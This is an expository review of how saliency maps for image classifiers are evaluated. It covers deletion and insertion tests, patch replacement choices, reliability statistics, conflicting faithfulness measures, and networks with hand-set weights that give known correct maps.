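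- Last-layer attention shows how much the classification token draws on each patch in the final layer.
- Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, to follow information from the patches to the classification token.
- Gradient Attention Rollout does the same after multiplying the weights by the gradient of a class score.
- Grad-SAM and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients in other ways.
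- Grad-CAM treats the patches as a coarse grid of features and works as it does in other networks.
- HiResCAM multiplies each feature value by its own gradient, whereas Grad-CAM uses an average gradient for the whole feature map.

### Leaving a patch out of the computation

For the deletion test, a program removed patches in the order the saliency map ranked them, 5% at a time. Three of the four removal methods replaced each patch with a fixed value. The researchers had rescaled the scans so that the average intensity was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. On this scale, "black" was −10 and "white" was +10, both outside the range of all the test scans. The third replacement was the lowest intensity in the scan itself, a value the classifier had already received as input.

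The fourth way, attention masking, needs no replacement. A token normally computes a score s for each patch and turns the scores into attention weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over all patches j.

Attention masking sets the attention score of a removed patch to minus infinity. This makes the patch's weight zero, and the other weights are scaled up so that they still add up to 1. If a token drew 50% of its information from patch A, 30% from B and 20% from C, then without A it draws 60% from B and 40% from C. This happens in every layer, so nothing from patch A reaches the prediction.

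A convolutional network such as ResNet50 can't do this, because it slides filters across the image and needs a value at every position. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs for a ResNet50 and dropped the corresponding tokens from a vision transformer, which has the same effect as attention masking. With half the patches black, the ResNet50 often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because it responded to the pattern of black squares. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or chose a related class.

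Jain and colleagues then checked whether a removal test could distinguish a network's own saliency map from other maps. They ranked the patches at random and by LIME maps from three networks, which were the network being tested, the same architecture trained from a different random start, and the other architecture. On the ResNet50, removing patches in any of the four orders changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, the network's own maps gave the fastest change and those from the retrained transformer came second, while the ResNet50's maps and the random ranking had little effect. A working test should produce the pattern seen on the transformer, since a network's own map ought to describe it best.

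After retraining on images with half the patches missing, the ResNet50 also began to distinguish the maps, but the transformer's behaviour hardly changed. Dropping tokens was therefore enough for the original transformer to distinguish the maps, whereas the ResNet50 needed retraining.

### Black hides the difference from chance

The table shows the deletion areas in the breast study, averaged over the three classes, for maps that explain a particular class. A lower area is better. The table omits GMAR, for which the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures.

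| Ranking of the patches | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With attention masking, the two best methods beat the random ranking by 0.176, and HiResCAM beats it by 0.095. With black patches, all the methods score between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random ranking scores 0.355. Someone who used only black patches would conclude that the maps contain almost no information about the classifier and that HiResCAM is slightly worse than chance.

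Most of this change comes from the random ranking. The areas for Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout stay between 0.323 and 0.347 whatever the replacement, while the random ranking's area rises from 0.355 to 0.512. Black patches apparently disrupt the classifier wherever they are, so the order in which they appear makes little difference.

Poolpol and colleagues write that fixed replacements in general make the methods perform much like random masking, and they suspect that off-distribution inputs are the cause. Their figures support the claim only for black patches. With white patches and with the lowest intensity, the two best methods outperform the random ranking, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. White is as far from the average intensity as black, so distance from the average alone does not explain the result. Scans often have a few very bright areas, which may make white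 (+10) less off-distribution than black (−10).

The study also reports that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first when the replacement is black, Grad-CAM ranks first when it is white or the lowest intensity, and the two tie when attention masking is used. But the largest difference between them is 0.010, and their confidence intervals overlap in every case. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, because both methods explained the same 116 scans and a scan-by-scan comparison would be more sensitive. The study does not report such a comparison, so the changes in first place could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger that the gap between the best maps and the random ranking nearly disappears.

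Attention masking produced the widest gap. This is encouraging, because informative maps should beat chance by a clear margin, but it doesn't prove that the test ranks the informative maps correctly. The breast classifier was trained only on complete scans, so a scan with most of its patches missing is still unusual for it, even if nothing replaces them. Jain and colleagues showed that their transformer could handle missing patches, but Poolpol and colleagues did not repeat that check on theirs.

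### Replacements that are supposed to be neutral

Researchers usually look for a neutral replacement, one that doesn't itself suggest any class. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, examined this idea on a ResNet50. They counted a replacement as neutral if an image made up entirely of it scored near zero for the class being explained. The constant colour that Petsiuk and colleagues used for deletion met this condition, and so did a sufficiently blurred copy of the photograph.

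They then compared a RISE map and a Grad-CAM map of a photograph of a flamingo, removing the most relevant pixels first. Grad-CAM did better when the removed pixels were replaced with the constant colour, but RISE did better when they were replaced with blur. Only the replacement had changed, so it must have reversed the result. The order of removal also mattered, because with blur Grad-CAM did better than RISE when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

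One reason is that the neutrality condition applies to a fully replaced image, whereas the test mostly uses images that are part original and part replacement. In a mixed image, the edges of a patch can themselves suggest a class. Brunke and colleagues point out that even an input of zeros produces internal signals, because the network's layers add constants.

The RISE map also scored better with blur than with the constant colour, although RISE had used that colour to make the map. Using the same replacement in the method and the test therefore does not always improve the score. The choice of replacement also changed the saliency maps themselves. On a photograph of a bird, RISE highlighted the left wing with one replacement and the feet with another.

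Brunke and colleagues conclude that such methods and tests should not be used in practice. This goes further than their evidence, because they show reversals on single photographs but not how often they occur. Averages over many images may be more stable. The breast study used averages, and the choice of replacement mainly changed how well the test distinguished maps from chance.

### Maps for one class and maps for no class

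Last-layer attention and Attention Rollout are missing from the table above because they are class-agnostic. They use only the attention weights, which are the same for every class, so a scan has one Attention Rollout map for both "benign" and "malignant". The gradient-based methods are class-specific because the gradient of the malignant score differs from the gradient of the benign score.

A deletion test follows the score of a single class, which puts class-agnostic maps at a disadvantage. Suppose one patch of a scan has a jagged edge that the classifier treats as evidence of malignancy, and another has a smooth edge that it treats as evidence against it. A class-agnostic map may correctly mark both. When the program removes the second patch, the malignant score rises, and the map's deletion area gets worse even though the classifier relied on that patch.

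Poolpol and colleagues therefore made a class-agnostic version of each gradient-based method by averaging its maps over the three classes. They also used the absolute values of the gradients in place of the positive part, so that evidence against a class counted as well. With attention masking, the deletion areas were:

| Method | Map for one class | Map for no particular class |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
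| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |

The best class-specific methods had an area 0.071 lower than last-layer attention, but among class-agnostic maps the best gradient-based method was only 0.004 ahead. Grad-CAM fell from joint first place to last, close to the random ranking's area of 0.512. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing which class the test will follow, rather than from finding relevant patches better.

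That is probably right, but the researchers changed two things at once by combining averaging with absolute gradients. Absolute gradients discard the difference between evidence for and against a class, which may have damaged Grad-CAM in a way that averaging alone would not. The researchers acknowledge that their class-agnostic versions may not be the best possible. Which comparison is fairer also depends on what the map is for. Someone who wants to know why a classifier chose "malignant" needs a map for that class, so the ability to provide one is an advantage for that purpose.

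### The same methods on other images

Poolpol and colleagues write that the success of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout agrees with an earlier comparison, *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025). The agreement means little, because that comparison included only these two methods. It covered four transformers on blood cell and breast ultrasound images. Barekatain and Glocker write that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but their tables show Gradient Attention Rollout ahead on deletion for two of the four transformers on both kinds of image. On blood cells, for instance, it had a deletion area of 0.42 with a standard vision transformer, compared with 0.60 for Grad-CAM.

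The result was very different in industrial inspection. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that, on a small vision transformer, the deletion area was 0.492 for Grad-CAM, 0.480 for a random ranking and 0.221 for Attention Rollout. Attention Rollout, which is class-agnostic, had by far the lowest, and so best, score. Grad-CAM, which had tied for first place on breast scans, did no better than the random ranking. An attribution method's good score on one classifier is therefore a poor reason to trust its maps of another.

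### Moving the map onto the tumour

Developers of medical classifiers sometimes try to improve saliency maps by changing how they train the classifier. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied one such technique on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three kinds of brain tumour. The training rewards a ResNet50 if its Grad-CAM map flips or shifts to match when the image is flipped or cropped. It did not use radiologists' outlines of the tumours, so any movement of the maps towards the tumours was a side effect.

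They compared this classifier with an ordinarily trained one, in five rounds that kept each patient's images together:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Highest point of the map on the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's values inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
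| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Both measures of location and the insertion area improved, but the deletion area got worse. A third removal test, which takes out whole regions of similar pixels, gave 0.57 for both classifiers. Akter and colleagues conclude that better location is not evidence of greater faithfulness.

Their figures are even less informative about faithfulness than this suggests, because the two sets of maps describe different classifiers. The insertion and deletion areas both rose by 0.05, which would also happen if the second classifier simply gave higher class scores. The areas also varied by 0.06 or 0.07 between the five rounds, more than the 0.05 rise.

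It isn't clear that a faithful map should lie on the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, showed that a classifier can identify the tumours in this collection with high accuracy from images that contain no information about the tumour. They attribute this to the radiologists' choice of which slice of each scan to include, which reveals something about the tumour. With ordinary training, Akter and colleagues' classifier recognised about 95% of pituitary tumours, but the highest point of its map lay on the tumour in only 7% of cases. The maps may have been wrong, or the classifier may have recognised these images by the surrounding anatomy. If it used the anatomy, moving the map onto the tumour without changing what the classifier used would make the map less faithful.

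*TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compared Grad-CAM and Attention Rollout on a single network that outlines foot ulcers in photographs. Using one network avoids the problem of comparing two classifiers. Grad-CAM maps matched the wound's location better, but Attention Rollout scored higher on faithfulness, measured as insertion area minus deletion area (−0.069 compared with −0.116 over 200 images). The difference was statistically significant but small, and both scores were negative, so neither method did well.

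### What a map on the lesion tells a clinician

A clinician who sees a map centred on a lesion knows that the attribution method gave that area high values. The map doesn't show whether the method is faithful, so the clinician can't tell from it whether the area also raised the classifier's score. Every class-specific method marked the lesion in an example malignant scan from the breast study, although their average deletion areas differed widely. Grad-CAM had the most diffuse map but was one of the two best methods.

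If the method has clearly beaten a random ranking on the same classifier, it is reasonable to think that the lesion contributed to the prediction, although this applies an average result to a single patient. The developer could check this directly by masking the lesion's patches and comparing the fall in the malignant score with the fall after masking the same number of patches elsewhere. Even a large fall would not rule out that the classifier also used something outside the lesion.

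A map that highlights an area away from any lesion can be more informative. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes classifiers that recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drains doctors use to treat them. A map that marked the drain would be a reason to distrust the classifier on untreated patients, however accurate it had been in tests. An unfaithful attribution method can also produce an odd map, so such a map is a reason to investigate before blaming the classifier.

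No map shows that the diagnosis is correct. Barekatain and Glocker's classifier labelled a benign breast lesion malignant with 79% confidence, while the Grad-CAM map marked the centre of the lesion. The classifier may well have used the right region and still misclassified it. The review for radiologists therefore advises confirming a finding independently even when the map is in the right position. This advice may be hard to follow. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists said that they had revised their own decisions about breast lesions when the classifier was 70–80% certain and the map looked plausible, conditions that the mislabelled benign lesion also met.

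## Whether the automatic tests agree with each other and with known answers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) applies to perturbation tests the reasoning psychologists use to judge questionnaires. Psychologists cannot see the trait a questionnaire is supposed to measure, just as nobody can see what a classifier relied on. They first check whether the questionnaire's results are consistent (reliability), then whether it measures the right thing (validity). A questionnaire must be reliable to be valid, but reliability does not guarantee validity.

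### Images as examiners

In their analogy, the classifier is the person under examination and each attribution method is a questionnaire. The perturbation test is the scoring key, and each image is an examiner who administers all the questionnaires. This gives three checks:

- **Agreement between images.** Each image produces a ranking of the attribution methods. Krippendorff's α measures how well these rankings match. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random.
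- **Agreement between attribution methods.** Spearman's ρ, a correlation of ranks, measures whether the images on which one method scores well are also those on which another does.
- **Agreement between tests.** Spearman's ρ measures whether the maps of one method that score well on one test also score well on another.

The second check is the least informative. A test that ignored the map and returned only the classifier's confidence would pass it perfectly, because it would give every method the same score on a given image.

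Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and used all 10,000 test images. They made saliency maps from gradients, gradients multiplied by the pixel values, deep Taylor decomposition (which is related to LRP) and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's average contribution across many combinations of pixels. As a baseline, they used an edge detector, whose output doesn't depend on the classifier.

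They scored the maps with AOPC, replacing 100 of the 1,024 pixels, either the most relevant first or the least relevant first. Another test replaced single pixels and correlated each drop in the class score with the pixel's value in the map. They ran every test with the average colour and with random colours. The agreement between images, α, was:

| Test | Average colour, edge detector included | Average colour, edge detector excluded | Random colours, edge detector included | Random colours, edge detector excluded |
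|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and all of these are well below that. Each method's average AOPC was very precise because it came from 10,000 images, but it was little help in predicting which method would score best on the next image. This matters more to someone who has to rely on a single map than to a researcher who wants the best method overall.

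A low α can have causes other than a bad test. One attribution method may be more faithful on frogs and another on trucks, and if two methods are equally good, their order on any image is random. Adding the edge detector, which clearly differed from the other methods, raised α from 0.37 to 0.48 even though the test was the same. With this test, α also rose with the number of replaced pixels, from 0.29 for 20 pixels to 0.48 for 100, so replacing more of the image might have raised it further.

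### Two orders of removal, opposite winners

The tests also ranked the methods differently by average score. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradients times pixel values scored best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, and gradients times pixel values scored worst.

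Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for this reversal. First, an edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour, and painting over such areas removes little information. Second, some maps have negative values, and for these "least relevant first" meant removing the evidence against the class first. The classifier was already at least 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing that evidence could hardly raise its score on them. On the 1,600 images where it was less confident, these maps did beat a random ranking. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from ranking strongly negative pixels as less relevant than pixels with a value of zero.

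Image by image, the single-pixel test's correlation with AOPC (most relevant first) ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for gradients. Even versions of AOPC that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations with each other of between 0.57 and 0.77.

The correlation between AOPC scores in the two orders of removal ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. A high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other. Unless the researchers reversed one of the scores, which they don't mention, SHAP mostly did badly in one order on the images where it did well in the other. This would happen if the class score falls easily for some images, whichever pixels are removed first.

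The experiment covered one classifier and one set of images. Tomsett and colleagues present it as an example of how the tests can be unreliable and advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own classifier.

### A more reliable test

Some tests do much better on the first check. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) used mosaics of four photographs in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. They assumed the evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs of that class. Their main measure, precision, is the share of a map's positive values that falls on those photographs. If the map for "tabby cat" has positive values totalling 6 on the two cats and 2 on the two sports cars, its precision is 0.75.

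On a ResNet50, α was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all of ImageNet. On VGG11, a smaller network, α was always below 0.6. So a test's reliability depends on the classifier and the images as well as the test itself.

This consistency is not evidence that high precision means a faithful map. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method that put all its importance on one arbitrary pixel of a cat photograph would get a perfect score. They also made mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog, on which precision was much lower. A faithful map should score badly there, because the features the classifier uses to recognise one breed also appear in the photographs of the other.

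Their other measures use negative values and usually ranked the attribution methods differently, and no method did well on every measure. Specificity, for instance, is the negative share of the importance assigned to the other photographs. B-cos networks, which are built so that their own computation yields a map, had high precision, but their specificity was near zero because their maps contain hardly any negative values.

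### Looking for tests that duplicate each other

If two tests always gave the same ranking, researchers could drop one of them. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues looked for such pairs among 14 tests. They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers, and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

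Stassin and colleagues compared the tests' rankings of saliency methods using Kendall's τ. For two tests, τ is the number of pairs of methods they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve methods form 66 pairs, so if two tests agree on 63 and disagree on 3, τ is 60/66, or about 0.91. They considered tests potentially redundant if τ was above 0.9.

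Two pairs of tests reached this level, one measuring how concise a map is and the other how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. None of the six faithfulness tests duplicated another, and no two even correlated significantly in all three settings. The two that agreed most both correlate a map's values with drops in the class score. The τ between them was 0.82 on one ImageNet classifier and 0.73 on the other.

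The dummy maps were random noise, an edge detector and a bright spot in the middle of the image. None of them uses the classifier, so a good test of faithfulness should rank them last. No test did so consistently, and one ranked the central spot best on one collection and worst on another.

The central spot may deserve a good rank, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. A good rank for the random map is harder to justify, but two tests that remove the most relevant parts first gave it one on the ResNet50 classifiers. Replacing scattered parts of the image may have disrupted the classifier wherever those parts were, as black patches apparently did in the breast MRI study.

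*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 15 attribution methods on nine measures, using three collections of photographs and two classifiers. Five measures concern faithfulness and three concern location. The ninth compares a method's map for the correct class with its map for another class chosen at random, where a similarity of 1 means that the two maps are identical.

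| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Highest point on the object | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.158 | 0.117 | 78.5% | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.264 | 0.277 | 70.9% | 0.612 |
| Averaged integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.458 | 85.1% | 0.400 |

Deconvolution looks better than integrated gradients on the deletion area and the pointing game, but it had the worst insertion area of any method. It also draws practically the same map for every class, so it can't explain why the classifier chose one over another. The comparison is approximate because the figures for deconvolution come from only one of the two classifiers.

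The last row is Kavak and Wachinger's own method, which averages integrated gradients over 16 starting images of random noise instead of one black image. It came first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two, so the tests can agree on the best method even when they disagree about mediocre ones. The tests of faithfulness may have been biased towards this method, because they replaced pixels with an average colour and noise also averages out to roughly mid-grey. But the method also did well on the measures of location and of similarity between classes, which don't replace any pixels.

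### Three definitions and a reversal

Disagreement between two tests is a fault only if both are meant to measure the same thing. Sarpong and Commey write that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One test checks whether a map's values add up to the difference between the class scores of the input and a reference input. Integrated gradients and other methods designed to have this property pass automatically, so passing does not show that they are good.

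Three other measures show how tests of faithfulness can conflict. Here s is the class score and x is the input.

**Infidelity** is the average squared gap between the change that a map predicts and the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²,

where I is what the test subtracts from the input and φ · I is the sum of the map's values φ, each multiplied by the amount subtracted at that place. Low values are good.

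**Sufficiency** is the loss of class score when only the selected part of the input remains. Low values are good because they mean this part is enough to support the class score.

**Comprehensiveness** is the drop in the class score when the selected part is removed. High values are good because they mean the classifier depends on this part.

Suppose a map gives a cow's head the value 0.5 and the grass 0.1. Removing the head lowers the cow score by 0.4, and removing the grass lowers it by 0.1. If each region is coded as 1 when present and 0 when missing, the map's values differ from these drops by 0.1 and 0, and the infidelity, which is the mean of the squared differences, is 0.005. Doubling both values in the map raises the infidelity to 0.185 but doesn't change sufficiency or comprehensiveness, because they depend only on which part the map selects.

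Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, like insertion and deletion, can rank two maps of the same photograph in opposite orders. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of two cows a cow score of 0.9. One map selects the whole left cow, and the other selects both cows' heads.

| Selected part | Score of this part alone | Score of the rest | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left cow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
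| Both heads | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

For an image of two cows, sufficiency gives the better score to a map of the left cow, because that cow alone is enough for the classifier to give the label. Comprehensiveness gives the better score to a map of the heads, because removing both heads lowers the classifier's performance more than removing the left cow. Both measurements are valid. The map of the left cow is right if it is meant to show enough evidence for the label, but wrong if it is meant to show evidence that the classifier cannot do without.

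Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can conflict with both of the others. Their model has four inputs that are either on or off, and switching an input off never raises the score. When all four are on, the score is 1. Switching off one input at a time lowers it by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05. Each map selects the two inputs to which it gives the highest values:

| Values in the map | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
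|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each map scores best on one measure. The first gives the exact effect of every input, so its infidelity is zero, but it scores worst on the other two measures. This can happen because the inputs work in combination, so the effects of removing them one at a time don't show the effect of removing two together.

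### Choosing a test for a loan refusal

These conflicts come from three choices that Shanklin and colleagues identify in every such test: comparison, assessment and aggregation. For the comparison, comprehensiveness removes the selected part of the input, while sufficiency removes everything else. In the assessment, a fall in the classifier's score counts for the map under comprehensiveness and against it under sufficiency, while under infidelity the size of the fall should match the map's values. For aggregation, these tests use a simple average, while others use a correlation.

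Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle these choices. Faithfulness requires a map to describe the classifier correctly, but a map is just a set of numbers, and what those numbers mean depends on what people use them for. Researchers therefore have to justify the test by the purpose of the explanation.

Their example is the notice of reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Congress wanted to make lenders less likely to discriminate by requiring them to explain themselves, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they could improve or correct errors. The Wells Fargo procedure takes the difference in score between the applicant and the approved reference profile and divides it among the applicant's factors. Each factor's share is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which the factors could be switched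 from one profile's values to the other's. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The procedure assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

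Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree about this applicant too, if they are applied to the risk score. Together the four factors raise it by 9.5:

| Reasons in the notice | Fall when these factors are corrected | Rise that these factors cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and credit use | 7 | 3 |

The second notice ranks higher on comprehensiveness because correcting its two factors helps the applicant more, while the first ranks higher on sufficiency because its two factors explain more of the score by themselves. The aim is to help applicants correct errors, which is a reason to use comprehensiveness here.

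Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so a rule based on each factor's separate effect would attribute the penalty to neither. They conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the bank's way of dividing joint effects but don't supply a rule to replace it.

They are more definite about the reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with someone who only just qualified. The procedure allows this, but the Wells Fargo researchers' example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every factor. An applicant compared with such a profile may learn how to become an excellent customer rather than how to qualify.

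### Tests that simply measure badly

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests they analysed define different quantities, so they reject the explanation that these tests disagree because they measure the same quantity badly. If that explanation were right, researchers should discard the inaccurate tests. But they leave open whether some choices, such as the reference that stands for a missing feature, reflect different purposes or measurement errors.

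Some of the evidence fits the second reading better. Tomsett and colleagues changed the ranking of attribution methods by replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, though both replacements were meant to remove information. It is also hard to think of a purpose for which a random map would be a good explanation. Tests may also penalise a method unfairly because its maps lead to a different loss of information, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). The paper therefore adjusts the scores for the expected loss.

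Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to measure the error directly. They used decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question in their trees was about a single pixel, so they knew which pixels each prediction depended on. They trained one tree on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds.

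Miró-Nicolau and colleagues made a map for each of 2,000 further images by marking the pixels that the tree had used to classify it. They scored these maps with AOPC, infidelity and two correlation tests. The maps were right by construction, so every test should have given a perfect score. None did, and the best result was 30% away from perfect. The researchers conclude that the tests are not reliable enough for real use.

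Their maps are a questionable standard, though. The tree shows which pixels mattered, but the researchers also had to decide how much each one mattered. They used impurity, a measure of how well a question in the tree sorts the training images. Infidelity measures whether a map's values predict changes in the output for one particular image, which impurity isn't designed to do. So even a flawless test would probably give these maps an imperfect infidelity score. The result shows that the tests don't score this particular map as perfect, but part of the 30% may be due to the map.

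### A network with hand-set weights

To check whether a test is valid, researchers need a classifier whose correct saliency map they know. Training a classifier on images in which only certain features reveal the class isn't enough, because the classifier may not use all of them. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a network trained on two images, one for each class. Each image contained one object in the centre and another near the edge, and both objects differed between the classes. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when it saw only the objects near the edge. With only the central objects, it was right half the time, no better than guessing, which showed that it had ignored them.

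Two images are an extreme case, but the same can happen with any number if there is more than one way to get the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore skipped training and set a network's weights by hand, so that they knew what it computed.

Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. About half of the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the patch's colour, and the rest are dark grey. The class is the patch colour with the most pixels. The network checks the colour of each pixel, counts the pixels of each colour, and turns the counts into class scores.

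The colour check uses only operations found in ordinary networks, mainly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. For whole numbers x and i, the expression

ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for i = N from the result for i = N − 1 gives a detector that outputs 1 only if x is exactly N. An image stores each colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue. The network adds up the outputs of three detectors, one for each number, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again. For orange, which is (255, 127, 0), a matching pixel gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If one of the numbers is wrong, the result is 0.

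This design determines the correct map. Every pixel of the winning colour counts equally for the class and has the value 1. Pixels of the other three colours count against the class and have the value −1, and background pixels have the value 0.

Zhang and colleagues also built a second version of the network that imitates how trained networks react to inputs unlike their training data. It has extra detectors that respond to any colour other than the background and the colours to be counted, and random connections feed their output into the counting. Black activates these detectors, although people can hardly distinguish it from the dark grey background. A test that blackens pixels therefore disturbs the count unpredictably.

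### What the known answer revealed

The researchers compared the maps from several attribution methods with the correct map. They used the F₁ score, which is high if a map marks most of the relevant pixels and little else, and set 0.5 as the pass mark.

Integrated gradients and occlusion passed if they used the true background colour to represent a missing pixel, and failed if they used black. LIME passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into patches. DeepSHAP, the version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for the class with evidence against it, so it passed only if the comparison ignored that distinction.

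Zhang and colleagues then checked the tests themselves. They ranked eight methods by how well their maps matched the pixels of the winning colour, and compared this ranking with those from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. The last of these changes N random pixels at a time and correlates the change in the class score with the sum of the map's values for those pixels. The rank correlations with the known answer were:

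| Test | Network that ignores unfamiliar colours | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests did worse on the network that reacts to unfamiliar colours, and insertion no longer correlated with the correct answer. The tests may have done even worse than the table shows. Correlations recalculated from the individual ranks that the paper lists for the second network are −0.36 for insertion, −0.19 for deletion and 0.02 for Sensitivity-N. The paper does not explain the difference, but by either set of figures insertion did not identify the correct maps.

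Integrated gradients ranked seventh of the eight methods against the known answer but first on both insertion and deletion, probably because the method and the tests all used black for missing pixels. Its maps therefore showed how the score differs from that of a black image, including the effects of the network's erratic response to black, which improved its results on both tests.

Unfamiliar colours don't explain the whole gap, since insertion reached only 0.42 on the network that ignores them. The rest probably comes partly from the answer key. The ranking considered only pixels of the winning colour, while insertion also rewards a map for putting last the pixels that count against the class. A method can do this well and still get a mediocre F₁ score, so researchers with a known answer still have to decide which part of it a map should reproduce.

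In another experiment, a network counted white pixels on a black background, where black really did mean that nothing was there, and output the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Ordinary tests don't work on remainders, because removing exactly 30 white pixels leaves the output unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the three tests to compare the output after each single pixel, which amounts to counting how many of the pixels changed so far were white. The tests then had correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 with the known answer, but such close agreement was almost guaranteed because the known answer was also the white pixels.

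### From artificial networks to trained ones

The experiment shows that an insertion score can be useless for identifying correct maps. It can't show how often this happens with trained classifiers, because the researchers chose how strongly their network would react to unfamiliar colours. A weaker reaction would presumably have given a correlation between 0.02 and 0.42.

The findings about attribution methods also carry over only to a limited extent. In the test Zhang and colleagues define, wrong maps on a single network refute the claim that a method works for all networks of that kind, but success on one network doesn't establish it. Few users need a method that works on every possible network, though. For someone with a particular trained classifier, a failure in the test is a reason to check, for example, whether integrated gradients gives a different map when it starts from another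 colour. Zhang and colleagues found that it did for a trained VGG16 on photographs, where changing the starting colour changed which objects the map highlighted.

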